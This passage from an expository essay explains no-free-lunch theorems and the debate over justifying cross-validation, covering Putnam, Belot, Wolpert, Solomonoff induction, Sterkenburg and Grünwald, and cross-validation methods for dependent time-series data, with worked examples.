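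*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) describes how any forecaster can be improved to cover a series it failed on. The improved forecaster follows the original until the original makes a mistake, then follows a rival that succeeds on that series until the rival makes a mistake, and keeps switching between them. If either of the two is eventually always right, the switching stops and the combined forecaster is eventually always right too. But the combined forecaster is also computable, so there is another series it fails on. Belot quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

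The combined forecaster succeeds on every series where the original does and on at least one more. This is consistent with the three-day example, in which all forecasters tie. When all outcomes are equally likely every day, the series on which a forecaster eventually stops making mistakes have a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the average.

### How common the failures are

Putnam's argument produces, for each forecaster, one series on which it fails, and that series might be a rare exception. Belot shows that the failures far outnumber the successes. After a forecaster's last mistake on a series, the rest of the series matches its predictions, so the forecaster and the finite record up to that point determine the whole series. The finite records can go in a numbered list, but there are too many infinite series to list this way, so any given forecaster fails on almost all of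 them.

This count doesn't help if the series must be computable, because the computable series can go in a numbered list too. Belot then uses a game in which two players take turns adding a block of values to a series. The helper wants the forecaster to succeed, and the spoiler wants it to fail. If the series has $n$ values when the spoiler's turn starts, the spoiler can add $n$ more, each the opposite of what the forecaster predicts, so that at least half of all predictions so far are wrong. The spoiler can do this on every turn, whatever the helper does, so the share of wrong predictions never shrinks to a negligible level.

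The spoiler only has to run the forecaster, so this strategy is computable. Mathematicians call a set of computable series effectively meagre if the spoiler has a computable strategy for staying out of it. Belot proves that, for every computable forecaster, the computable series it learns form an effectively meagre set. This holds even if a forecaster can make infinitely many mistakes and still count as learning a series, provided the fraction of its predictions that are wrong goes to zero. Belot also proves similar results for forecasters that give probabilities.

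A meagre set can still have probability 1. In endless tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads settles at 1/2 with probability 1, yet the series with this property form a meagre set. Belot's result needs no prior over problems because it measures size without probabilities, so a baker can't use it to work out how likely a forecasting model is to fail.

Belot also pairs every forecaster with an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite, so the two cannot both do well on the same series. "Repeat" and "switch" are such a pair if their first guesses differ.

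### The dispute over the uniform average

Wolpert interpreted the 1996 theorem to mean that, for any two learning algorithms, each is better in as many situations as the other, if the situations are "appropriately weighted". Critics objected to the weights. If all eight oatmeal histories are equally likely, 111 and 110 are equally likely, so two tasty breakfasts are no evidence about the third. The same is true after a thousand. Rao and colleagues wrote in 1995 that this describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If they are right, we should expect all learners to tie.

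Equal weights express a strong opinion, even though they look neutral. Before the first breakfast, someone who gives equal weight to every possible history of 100 days is 96% sure that between 40 and 60 of the breakfasts will be tasty. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that, for endless series, this person is certain that the long-run share of tasty breakfasts will be 1/2 and that no program generates the series.

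There is also more than one way to be uniform. Suppose the oatmeal has the same unknown probability of being tasty every day, and every value of that probability is equally likely. After $k$ tasty breakfasts in $n$ days, the probability that the next one is tasty is then

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which is 3/4 after two tasty breakfasts out of two. Under this prior, the expected error over the three days is 7/18 for "repeat" and 11/18 for "switch". The theorem with noise uses uniformly distributed probabilities too, but it draws a separate one for each kind of bowl. So it is mainly the lack of any connection between cases, rather than uniformity as such, that makes the data useless.

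The lack of connection also means that no labelling rule is worth finding. With 40 yes/no features there are about a trillion kinds of bowl. If all kinds are equally common and each has its own random $p(x)$, a rule chosen in advance almost certainly has a true error extremely close to 1/2. Even the best of a million such rules would probably beat 1/2 by only a millionth or two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use this point to reconcile the theorem with proofs in learning theory that the rule with the lowest training error does nearly as well as the best rule available. Both can be true because, under the uniform average, the best rule is hardly better than the worst.

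Wolpert wrote that real problems are not uniformly distributed and that this is why some algorithms do better than others in practice. He defended the uniform average as a way to compare methods across all priors, arguing, as for optimisation, that each prior favouring one algorithm has a counterpart favouring its rival. He concluded that people who believe the real prior suits their algorithm have to show it.

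Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has no better justification for weighting priors equally than for weighting problems equally. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the probability of a learning situation at all, as if some physical process drew learning situations at random.

The critics are right that nobody has justified the equal weighting of problems behind the claim that all algorithms are equally good on average. But Wolpert's demand on the users of an algorithm doesn't depend on that weighting. Putnam's argument and that of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David both show that every method fails on some problems, and neither assumes that all problems are equally likely.

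Giraud-Carrier and Provost distinguish a weak assumption, that real problems are not uniformly distributed, from a strong one, that we know roughly how they are distributed. Only the strong assumption helps, as in the baker's search. We have to know whether tasty days tend to cluster or alternate to choose between "repeat" and "switch".

### Whether experience can supply the assumption

A method's inductive bias is the set of assumptions by which it prefers some continuations of the data to others. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that justifying a bias by its past success itself requires an inductive bias.

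No-free-lunch theorems for learning start from a counting result. Suppose a function assigns one of $k$ values to each of $n$ inputs, and we have observed its values at $m$ of them. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations, and for any unobserved input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions give each possible value.

Their example has 19 inputs and 19 values, both numbered from 0 to 18. The observations are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and the question is what $f(0)$ is. Most people would say 0, because $f(x)=x$ fits. But $19^{16}$ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 answers has the support of exactly $19^{15}$ of them. One of the others is

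$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18, like the hours on a clock. It matches all three observations and gives $f(0)=9$.

Family size alone does not favor $f(x)=x$ over the cubic function above, because each belongs to a family of 361 functions. The line belongs to the family of straight lines $a_1x+a_0$. The general family of cubic functions has 130,321 members, but the cubic above also belongs to the smaller family of functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. This smaller family looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the observations, but they argue that nothing in the mathematics distinguishes it from the family of straight lines if we set aside our liking for straight lines. A learner restricted to either family does badly if the truth is the function from the other.

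A corollary extends the count from inputs to whole problems. If we number the possible functions, a sequence of learning problems is itself a function from position in the sequence to problem number, so the same count applies. After any number of solved problems, each possible next problem is consistent with equally many continuations. If the oatmeal example runs in three-day rounds and "repeat" has beaten "switch" in each of the first ten, all eight histories are still possible in round eleven, and each begins equally many of the possible futures. The ten wins are evidence for "repeat" only if we assume that later rounds resemble earlier ones.

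Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution, using an unlimited population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 values. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives if its function returns that number. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function returns the right value for those three. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 of these survivors lives through a new input on day four, the same rate as on day one. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if the original population was already weighted towards functions like $f(x)=x$.

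### A bias towards short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a version of Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It considers every computer program that could produce the series and gives a program of $L$ bits a weight of $2^{-L}$. Programs that contradict the record drop out, and the rest vote on the next value with their weights. (Programs may also give probabilities, in which case they lose weight gradually.)

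Suppose there have been three tasty breakfasts, each recorded as 1. The programs "print 1 forever" and "print 1 three times, then 0 forever" both fit this record. If the first is 10 bits long and the second is 20, the first gets $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times the weight, so between these two the method strongly favours a fourth tasty breakfast. Since both programs fit the data equally well, this preference comes entirely from the method's bias towards shorter programs.

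The method assigns any series at least $2^{-L}$ times the probability that a program of $L$ bits assigns it. Its total loss, again in bits, is therefore at most $L$ more than the program's, however long the series is and whatever produced it.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length from what they call an information vantage point, where programs can use everything already available to the forecaster. For example, a short command can download the full text of *Hamlet*, so a program doesn't need to contain it. They prove that, up to a constant, a rival's advantage over their method is at most the amount of information about the series that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks. A program that contains next year's sports results would easily beat their method, but nobody today can write it. They concede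 that their method may predict badly, but guarantee that no realistic alternative would do much better.

### Objections to the bias

Solomonoff induction learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. A computer can approximate its predictions, and the approximations eventually converge, but there is no general way to tell how close they are at any point. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who needs a forecast by tomorrow has to stop the approximation at some point. A program that includes a rule for when to stop is an ordinary computable forecaster, so there is some computable series that it fails to learn. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that the method is an ideal and not a practical algorithm.

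The choice of language is also a problem. Translating programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator, which matters little for a very long series. But for any particular series, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which "print 1 three times, then 0 forever" is the shortest program, and Solomonoff induction in that language would predict a bad fourth breakfast. The information vantage point is a partial answer, because it lets us use every language we already have, but the guarantee still holds only up to a constant that depends on the underlying computer.

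Such constants matter when the forecast window is short. A guarantee of losing at most 100 bits more than the best program is no use over 30 yes/no days, since a forecaster that assigns 50% every day loses only 30 bits in total. The 100-bit limit covers the whole series, so after a long record the method may already have incurred most of that loss. But the theorem does not limit when the losses occur, and the rest could all fall within the forecast window.

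Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity explains the guarantee. The proof that the method learns every computable pattern requires only that each program has some positive weight. The weights could favour some long programs over shorter ones, so the proof gives no reason to prefer short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that modern neural networks roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they call the evidence preliminary. Sterkenburg had already objected to this kind of comparison because any computable method counts as an approximation under a suitable choice of language and computing limits.

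Another argument for simplicity does not assume that the truth is simple. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026), argues that we should prefer small or inflexible families of rules because their performance on past data is a better guide to their true performance, provided that all data are independent draws from one distribution. In the example with 19 values, some cubic function fits any three observations, so a perfect fit is no evidence of a real pattern. If the values were random, some straight line would fit all three only one time in 19, so a perfect fit is some evidence. But the family $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ would also fit one time in 19, if someone had chosen it before seeing the data. The argument therefore supports choosing a small family in advance, but it does not favor the straight lines over this other family.

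## Why the theorem covers cross-validation, and the replies

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning applies to any fixed rule that turns data into predictions, including the rule of choosing a model by cross-validation and predicting with it. Cross-validation can look like an exception because it only uses the data to choose between other methods and predicts nothing itself. Someone who accepts that no forecasting model is best everywhere may still hope that cross-validation will find the best one for each series.

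### Cross-validation as a single rule

Wolpert answers this with an example of two scientists who have the same list of favourite learning methods. One of them picks a method by cross-validation, fits it to all the data and makes predictions. The other does the same but uses anti-cross-validation, picking the method with the highest held-out loss.

Once the list is fixed, the data determine everything the first scientist does, including the scores, the choice and the final predictions. The procedure is therefore one function from data to predictions, and the theorem covers it like any other. Random splits don't change this, just as randomness made no difference for search algorithms. The second scientist's procedure is also such a function, so the two scientists make the same number of errors on unseen cases, averaged over all problems with equal weight.

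The theorem also covers a procedure that uses cross-validation to choose between cross-validation and another method, because that procedure is still a function from data to predictions.

### "Repeat" after twenty good days

Suppose the oatmeal has been tasty for 21 days in a row. "Repeat" was right on all 20 scored days and "switch" on none, so cross-validation selects "repeat" and anti-cross-validation selects "switch". The forecast window is the next three days, which have eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty.

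| Next three days | Errors of "repeat" | Errors of "switch" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 3 | "repeat" |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | "repeat" |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | "repeat" |
| 000 | 1 | 2 | "repeat" |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | "switch" |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | "switch" |
| 001 | 2 | 1 | "switch" |
| 010 | 3 | 0 | "switch" |

Each forecaster wins four times, and each makes 12 errors in total.

This count gives all eight continuations equal weight. Suppose instead that each day matches the previous one with the same unknown probability, independently of the other days, and that every value of this probability was equally likely at the start. After 20 matches out of 20, "repeat" then has about a 98.9% chance of winning the three-day window. The two calculations use the same record and differ only in the assumption about how the days are connected.

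### Problems on which anti-cross-validation wins

Wolpert concedes that problems on which the second scientist wins are difficult to produce, although the theorem implies that there are as many of them as problems on which the first wins, weighted by the size of the win. They are easy to produce when the candidates are very simple. Suppose a box holds four packets of oats, each tasty or not, and a household opens one a day. The candidates are "always tasty" and "never tasty". After three days, cross-validation selects the candidate that has been right more often and uses it to predict day four.

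| Good packets in the box | Possible orders | Cross-validation right on day four | Anti-cross-validation right on day four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 8 |

If the box holds two good packets and two bad ones, cross-validation is wrong every time, because whichever kind was more common in the first three days has run out. A deck of cards shows a weaker form of the same effect. If 7 of the first 10 cards are red, 19 red and 23 black cards remain. The next card then has a 55% chance of being black, so "always black" is the better forecast despite its worse record.

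So a household that buys mixed boxes should use anti-cross-validation, and one whose boxes each come entirely from a good batch or a bad batch should use cross-validation. If all 16 orders have equal weight, the two methods do equally well on average.

Preferring cross-validation therefore requires an assumption about how the candidates relate to the problems that arise. According to Wolpert, nobody has formalised this assumption. Researchers often argue about other biases, such as a preference for smooth functions or for models with few parameters, but not about this one. The same assumption also justifies contests that rank learning methods on hidden test data. Wolpert describes cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, since scientists also prefer theories that fit data gathered after the theory was proposed.

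### The two professors

One reply is that cross-validation has usually picked good models in the past, so it will probably continue to do so. Wolpert tests this kind of reasoning with the example of two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design a search algorithm for every problem they receive. We know whose algorithm did better on each past problem.

Suppose Smith has won most of the contests against Jones. One way to predict future contests is to expect Smith to keep winning. Another is to expect Jones to start winning because Jones has been losing. Both rules turn a record of yes/no answers into a prediction about a new case, so the theorem applies to them. The second rule does better in as many possible worlds as the first, even if Jones always submits random search instead of designing an algorithm.

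Most people would still bet on Smith, because Smith probably understands something about these problems that will also be true of the next ones. But this is an assumption about Smith and the problems, and Smith's wins alone can't establish it. The same limit applies to the ten three-day rounds that "repeat" won and to the past successes of cross-validation.

### The argument from random sampling

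Hicks (1995), in *NFL Summary*, a message to a mailing list for neural-network researchers, argued that cross-validation cannot consistently mislead, because it only takes random samples of how well each model predicts. If the data have structure that some candidate captures, cross-validation will tend to find that candidate. If not, all candidates are equally useless and the choice doesn't matter. Hicks concluded that cross-validation is never worse than anti-cross-validation on average over the samples from any fixed problem.

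The box with two good packets is a counterexample. The problem is fixed and the order is random, but cross-validation is always wrong about the last packet. Hicks's conclusion would hold for this box if the household could draw the fourth packet from all four again, including those already eaten. Both candidates would then be right half the time. The argument therefore holds only if future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, and in the same way. Hicks mentioned an assumption of this kind but presented it as minor. For a time series it is substantial, because past dates never recur.

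Others on the list wanted assumptions to be explicit. In *NFL and practice*, Zhu (1995) compared a method that works without assumptions to a perpetual motion machine. In the same thread, Wolpert added that the theorem holds even if we consider only data on which one candidate is far ahead, like the 20-day record of "repeat". A forecaster who follows cross-validation only in such clear cases, and otherwise picks at random, therefore still gains nothing on average.

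Jörg Lemm, a physicist, objected on the list that real measurements nearly always blend neighbouring values. A slow thermometer, for example, mixes this minute's temperature with the last minute's, which makes successive readings similar and gives "repeat" an advantage for physical reasons. Such knowledge can justify a choice of forecaster. Zhu replied that we need to know the scale on which a function is smooth, not just that it is somewhat smooth. Knowing that a thermometer blends readings over a minute doesn't help us predict whether tomorrow will be as warm as today.

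### The mean and the maximum of sixteen draws

The dispute then moved to the journal *Neural Computation*. In *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, Zhu and Rohwer (1996) set out to show with numerical examples that cross-validation, like any other method, cannot be good under every prior. In the best-known example, the task is to estimate the centre of a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1 from 16 independent draws. One candidate is the mean of the draws, and the other is the largest draw, which is obviously a bad estimate. Cross-validation takes one extra draw and picks whichever candidate is closer to it.

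Zhu had posted results for this example to the mailing list, averaged over 10,000 samples. The table adds anti-cross-validation, whose error can be calculated from the others. In every sample, cross-validation picks either the mean or the maximum and anti-cross-validation picks the other, so their errors have the same sum as the errors of the mean and the maximum.

| Method | Average squared error |
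|---|---|
| Always the mean | 0.06 |
| Always the maximum | 3.44 |
| Cross-validation on one extra draw | 0.56 |
| Anti-cross-validation on one extra draw | 2.94 |

The largest of 16 draws is typically about 1.8 above the centre. If the extra draw is more than about 0.9 above the centre, it is closer to the maximum than to the mean, so cross-validation picks the maximum. This happens about one time in five.

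In this example, cross-validation has nine times the error of the mean, but only a fifth of the error of anti-cross-validation. Kevin Cherkauer, another participant in the thread, thought the fair comparison was with anti-cross-validation, since people use cross-validation when they don't know which candidate is better. Zhu replied that everyone in the example knows the distribution is Gaussian, which implies that the mean is better, and that cross-validation doesn't use this knowledge. Both are right, because the example shows that cross-validation can hurt someone who already has good reason to prefer one candidate, but it doesn't support the idea that cross-validation is no better than anti-cross-validation.

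Zhu also described a more realistic choice, between the mean and the median when the distribution is either Gaussian or Cauchy. Cauchy draws include such extreme values that the mean of a thousand of them is no more accurate than a single draw. The median works reasonably well for both distributions, while the mean is best for the Gaussian and useless for the Cauchy. Whether it is worth using extra data to choose between the mean and the median depends on how likely each distribution was to begin with, which is again a prior.

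Goutte (1997), in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, replied that Zhu and Rohwer had used a hold-out set of one point, which is a very weak form of cross-validation. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out each of the 16 draws in turn, computes both candidates from the other 15, and averages the 16 squared errors. Rivals and Personnaz (1999), in *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, calculated that the expected scores are about 1.07 for the mean and 4.31 for the maximum. With such a large gap, leave-one-out always selects the mean.

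### Why leave-one-out keeps choosing the larger model

Rivals and Personnaz thought this test was too easy, since any reasonable method would choose the mean over the maximum. They tried a harder choice, between two models that are both correct on average. The data come from a constant plus independent noise, $y = 1 + w$, measured at $N$ evenly spaced values of an input $x$. One model fits a constant, and the other fits a straight line, whose slope is an unnecessary parameter because the true slope is zero.

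In a million simulated samples, leave-one-out wrongly selected the line in 19.7% of cases with 10 observations, 17.0% with 30, 16.1% with 100 and 15.8% with 1,000. More data barely help. To see why, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise, and let $z$ be the estimated slope divided by its standard error. Since the true slope is zero, $z$ is approximately standard normal for any large $N$.

1. Adding the slope always improves the fit to the training data. It lowers the average squared error there by $\sigma^2 z^2/N$.
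2. Leaving points out corrects for this flattering fit. When $N$ is large, the correction raises the line's score by about $2\sigma^2/N$ more than the constant's.
3. Leave-one-out therefore selects the line if $\sigma^2 z^2/N > 2\sigma^2/N$, which simplifies to $z^2>2$.

More data make the scores more precise, but they also shrink the difference between the two models at the same rate, so the sample size cancels out. The error rate therefore settles at 15.7% instead of falling to zero, because that is the probability that a standard normal variable is further than $\sqrt2$ from zero.

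This also means that choosing the line by mistake adds little error when $N$ is large. The expected squared error on a new observation is $\sigma^2(1+1/N)$ for the constant and $\sigma^2(1+2/N)$ for the line. The gap is $0.1\sigma^2$ with 10 observations and $0.001\sigma^2$ with 1,000. These figures somewhat understate the added error, because leave-one-out selects the line in exactly those samples where the estimated slope is furthest from the truth. For large $N$, the line's extra error in those samples averages about $3.6\sigma^2/N$, which with 1,000 observations is still less than half a percent of the noise variance.

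Rivals and Personnaz recommend statistical tests instead. A test with a 5% risk wrongly selects the line in 5% of samples, by construction. But it also misses a real slope more often than leave-one-out does. If the true slope is twice its standard error, the line predicts better on average. With many observations, leave-one-out selects the line about 72% of the time in this case, and the 5% test only about 52%. The simulations include a process with a real slope, but the slope is so steep that both methods always find it when the noise is moderate.

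The better method therefore depends on the purpose. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that cross-validation often suits people who want accurate predictions under squared error, but not people who want to know which inputs are related to the outcome. A forecaster usually wants accurate predictions and can tolerate a model that includes an unrelated input if its slope is almost zero.

In all of these examples, the new observations come from the same distribution as the old ones. The exchange therefore shows how efficiently cross-validation uses data when the past is a fair sample of the future, but it cannot show whether the past is a fair sample, which is the subject of Wolpert's argument.

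### A justification relative to the candidates

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question the step that turns cross-validation into a single rule. Wolpert fixes the list of candidates and then asks whether the resulting function from data to predictions is justified. But cross-validation takes two inputs, the data and the candidates, and the user's assumptions go into the choice of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we should expect cross-validation only to do nearly as well as possible with the candidates it receives, and that the user is at fault if none of them is any good.

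This standard separates cross-validation from its opposite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove this for a simplified form of cross-validation with $m$ candidates and $n$ observations drawn independently from one distribution. The procedure fits every candidate on the first half of the data, counts its errors on the second half, and keeps the fitted candidate with the fewest errors. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

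Let $L_k$ be the true error rate of candidate $k$ after fitting, and $\widehat L_k$ its error rate on the second half. Let $s$ be the selected candidate and $b$ the one with the lowest true error rate.

1. The cost of selecting $s$ instead of $b$ splits into three parts:
$$L_s-L_b=(L_s-\widehat L_s)+(\widehat L_s-\widehat L_b)+(\widehat L_b-L_b).$$
2. The middle part is never positive, because $s$ has the lowest held-out error rate. The last part is zero on average, because the second half of the data has no influence on which candidate is $b$.
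3. What remains is $L_s-\widehat L_s$, the amount by which the held-out score flatters the selected candidate. It is at most the largest of the $m$ differences $L_k-\widehat L_k$, which we can call $M$.
4. Each $\widehat L_k$ is an average of $n/2$ independent values between 0 and 1. For any $\eta>0$, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma gives
$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\eta\frac n2(L_k-\widehat L_k)}\right]\le e^{\eta^2n/16}.$$
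5. The exponential for $M$ is one of these $m$ exponentials, so it is at most their sum, and its expectation is at most $m\,e^{\eta^2n/16}$. Taking logarithms gives
$$\mathbb{E}[M]\le\frac{2\log m}{\eta n}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$
6. The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta=4\sqrt{\log m/n}$, where it equals $\sqrt{\log m/n}$.

Averaging over the first half of the data as well gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[L_s]\le\min_k\mathbb{E}[L_k]+\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}}.$$

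With 50 candidates and 1,000 observations, the extra term is about 0.06, so if the best candidate is wrong 20% of the time on average, the selected one is wrong at most about 26% of the time. The number of candidates matters little because only its logarithm enters the term. With 5,000 candidates, the term is still only 0.09. Reducing the term to 0.01 with 50 candidates, however, takes about 39,000 observations.

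The same proof with the signs reversed shows that the expected error rate of anti-cross-validation is at least that of the worst candidate minus $\sqrt{\log m/n}$. So if the error rates of the best and worst candidates differ by more than twice this term (about 0.13 in the example), cross-validation has the lower expected error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that they cannot imagine a condition that would support an interesting guarantee for anti-cross-validation. The box with two good and two bad packets provides such a condition, but it breaks their assumption of independent draws, because drawing a good packet makes the next one less likely to be good.

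### What the bound leaves open

Independent draws from a single distribution make the held-out error rate a fair estimate of the true one, and the proof uses this in steps 2 and 4. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the assumption can be weakened to stationarity but not much further, so drift between the held-out data and the forecast window can invalidate the bound. They also accept that trusting the candidate with the best record is itself a bias. In their view, assuming independent draws from one distribution already makes this bias part of the problem, and the bias is provably a good one under that assumption.

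Wolpert has two objections to bounds of this kind. One is that they measure error over all cases, not just unseen ones. This rarely matters much in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a result that the two expected error rates differ by at most $n/2^d$ when there are $n$ observations and $d$ yes/no features, with all combinations of features equally likely. With 40 features and a million observations, the difference is less than one in a million.

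Wolpert's other objection is more serious for a forecaster. The bound fixes the unknown distribution and averages over the data sets it could produce, whereas a forecaster has one data set and doesn't know the distribution. Suppose each day differs from the previous one with probability 0.6, independently of the other days, so "switch" is the better forecaster. A run of 20 days in which "repeat" is always right has a probability of about one in 90 million, so it hardly affects the average in the bound. But if that run occurs, cross-validation selects the wrong forecaster. To calculate how likely it is, given those 20 days, that cross-validation chose wrongly, we need a prior over the possible probabilities of change.

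The bound applies to a candidate fitted on half of the data, but most people refit the selected model on all of it before they forecast. Refitting usually helps, but the proof doesn't cover it. Hicks pointed out that refitting adds the assumption that the setting chosen on part of the data still suits the model fitted on all of it.

Wolpert showed that the data and the list of candidates cannot justify cross-validation on their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald showed that one further assumption, independent draws from one distribution, is enough to justify it relative to the candidates and to rule out its opposite. They don't claim to justify that assumption, and they say any attempt to do so leads back to the philosophical problem of induction. For "repeat" and "switch", the assumption would be that changes in the oatmeal occur independently and with a constant probability. Someone who knows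 the cook might have good reason to believe this, but the 20 breakfasts could have been identical even if the cook were about to run out of good oats.

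## What cross-validation can tell when the process is stable

A stationary process has the same probabilities next week as it had last week. This rules out drift, but it doesn't make the days independent of each other, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald's $\sqrt{\log m/n}$ bound on the excess error from selection assumes independent draws. Cross-validation can still select the wrong model when neighbouring values are alike. Even the right model can forecast worse than a rival because the forecast window is short.

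### How neighbouring values distort the scores

Suppose the temperature in a cellar varies around a fixed average with a variance of 1, in suitable units, and readings $d$ days apart have a correlation of $0.9^d$. The owner wants to forecast the temperature ten days ahead and considers two rules. One predicts the average, with an expected squared error of 1. The other copies the training value from the nearest date, with an expected squared error of $2(1-0.9^d)$ if that date is $d$ days away.

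In leave-one-out cross-validation, the nearest training date is always one day away, so the copying rule has an error of 0.2 and easily beats the average. But ten days ahead, its expected error is 1.30, and the average is the better forecast. A longer record doesn't fix this, because every held-out day still has a neighbour in the training data.

Cross-validation can estimate the error correctly even when the data are dependent. If the owner wanted a forecast for tomorrow, 0.2 would be the correct score for the copying rule. But according to *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025), cross-validation can misjudge the error when the correlations among the training data differ from those between the training data and the points to predict. They differ in the cellar because the held-out days are one day from the training data, while the day to forecast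 is ten days away.

The same mismatch affects smoothing methods, which estimate a curve by averaging nearby points. Arlot and Celisse cite a 1986 proof by Hart and Wehrly that cross-validation overfits when it is used to choose how widely to average positively correlated data, so the resulting curve follows the noise too closely.

A random split can even make a model appear to predict pure noise. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, compared two kinds of five-fold cross-validation on such data. The apparent correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.32 with shuffled folds and 0.004 with contiguous blocks. Noise can leak between folds when each target covers several days. If a baker forecasts total sales for the next seven days, the totals that start on Monday and on Tuesday have six days in common. A model trained on one total has been fitted to most of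 the sales that make up the other, even if daily sales are independent.

### Blocks and gaps

The cellar's owner can fix leave-one-out by dropping the nine days on either side of each held-out day from the training data. The nearest training day is then ten days away, the copying rule scores 1.30, and cross-validation selects the average.

Leaving gaps around the held-out values removes much of the training data when the folds are random. In their 2019 comparison, Cerqueira and colleagues describe a "modified" cross-validation that draws the folds at random and then removes every training value within a certain distance of a held-out one. With five folds and a distance of one day, a value stays in the training data only if it and both its neighbours are outside the held-out fold. This leaves about $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the data. With a distance of two days, only 33% remains, and the model may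 fit poorly. hv-blocked cross-validation, which holds out contiguous blocks with a gap on each side, avoids most of this loss. With 200 values, five blocks and a gap of two days, each round loses at most 4 of its 160 training values.

How wide the gap should be depends on how quickly the dependence fades. A common measure is the mixing coefficient $\beta(d)$. It compares the true probability of an event with the probability it would have if the series up to some date were independent of the series from $d$ days later, and takes the largest difference over all events. Li proves that if no loss exceeds $M$, dependence on later training data can change the expected loss on a held-out day by at most

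$$2M\,\beta(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the distance to the first later day in the training data.

For example, suppose each day's oatmeal matches the previous day's with probability 0.9, independently of earlier matches. Then $\beta(d)=\tfrac12\times0.8^d$, and with a loss of 0 or 1 the limit is $0.8^\delta$. It falls below 0.01 when the first later training day is 21 days away. If the probability of a match is 0.55, the limit is $0.1^\delta$ and three days are enough. (The problem arises only for models that fit something to the data. "Repeat" and "switch" have no parameters, so later data can't influence them.)

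The limit depends on the distance to the later data, not its amount. This fits the noise experiment, where both procedures trained on the same amount of later data, but only the shuffled folds put it next to nearly every held-out value. For a real series, though, nobody knows the mixing coefficients. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, called such conditions plausible but hard to check, and found almost no research on estimating them from data.

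Rolling-origin validation never trains on later data, but it has a drawback too, because using more data for training in the first round leaves less to score. Li considers the smallest share of the data that any round trains on and the share that is scored. If no round trains on later data, these shares add up to at most 1, because the round that scores the earliest held-out value can train only on the values before it. In the twelve-month example from the first section, rolling-origin validation starts with three months of training data and scores the other nine, so the shares add up to exactly 1. Blocked four-fold validation trains on nine months in every round and scores all twelve, but when it scores months 1–3, it trains only on later months.

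### When plain k-fold works for autoregressive models

An autoregressive model predicts each value from a fixed number of previous ones. With two previous values as inputs, the bakery's sales of 20, 22, 18, 24, 26 and 28 loaves become four rows:

| Inputs | Target |
|---|---|
| 20, 22 | 18 |
| 22, 18 | 24 |
| 18, 24 | 26 |
| 24, 26 | 28 |

Plain k-fold cross-validation assigns these rows to folds at random. *A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that this procedure is valid for purely autoregressive models if the models' errors are uncorrelated. It is valid even though a held-out row's target can still appear as an input in other rows, as the second row's target of 24 does in the third and fourth rows.

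The reason is that each row contains the recent values on which its target depends. The model uses them to predict the target, just as it would in a real forecast, and only the error remains. If the errors are uncorrelated, the errors in the training rows don't help predict the error in the held-out row, so the held-out row is about as good a test as a new observation. The copying rule in the cellar is different because it uses the temperature from the day after the held-out one, which is never available in a real forecast.

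The condition that a model's errors be uncorrelated holds, for example, when the model contains a more suitable model as a special case, so including too many past values is safer than including too few. If sales depend on the same weekday last week and the model uses only the last two days, its errors will be correlated, and the k-fold score may be too low. A forecaster can test the errors for correlation before trusting the score.

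Bergmeir and colleagues also simulated 1,000 stationary series of 200 values from each of three processes. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, cross-validation estimated a model's error more accurately than a test on the end of the series, provided the model was correctly specified. They object that the comparison favoured cross-validation, because it averaged over several folds while the other test used a single hold-out. In their own experiments, cross-validation also did well on stationary artificial series, but not on real series that changed over time.

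Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not quite enough. Let $\mu_i$ be the expected value of $y_i$ given its past, $\varepsilon_i=y_i-\mu_i$ the unpredictable remainder, and $\tilde\mu_i$ the prediction of a model fitted without row $i$. The squared error on row $i$ is then

$$(y_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2=\varepsilon_i^2+(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2+2\mu_i\varepsilon_i-2\tilde\mu_i\varepsilon_i.$$

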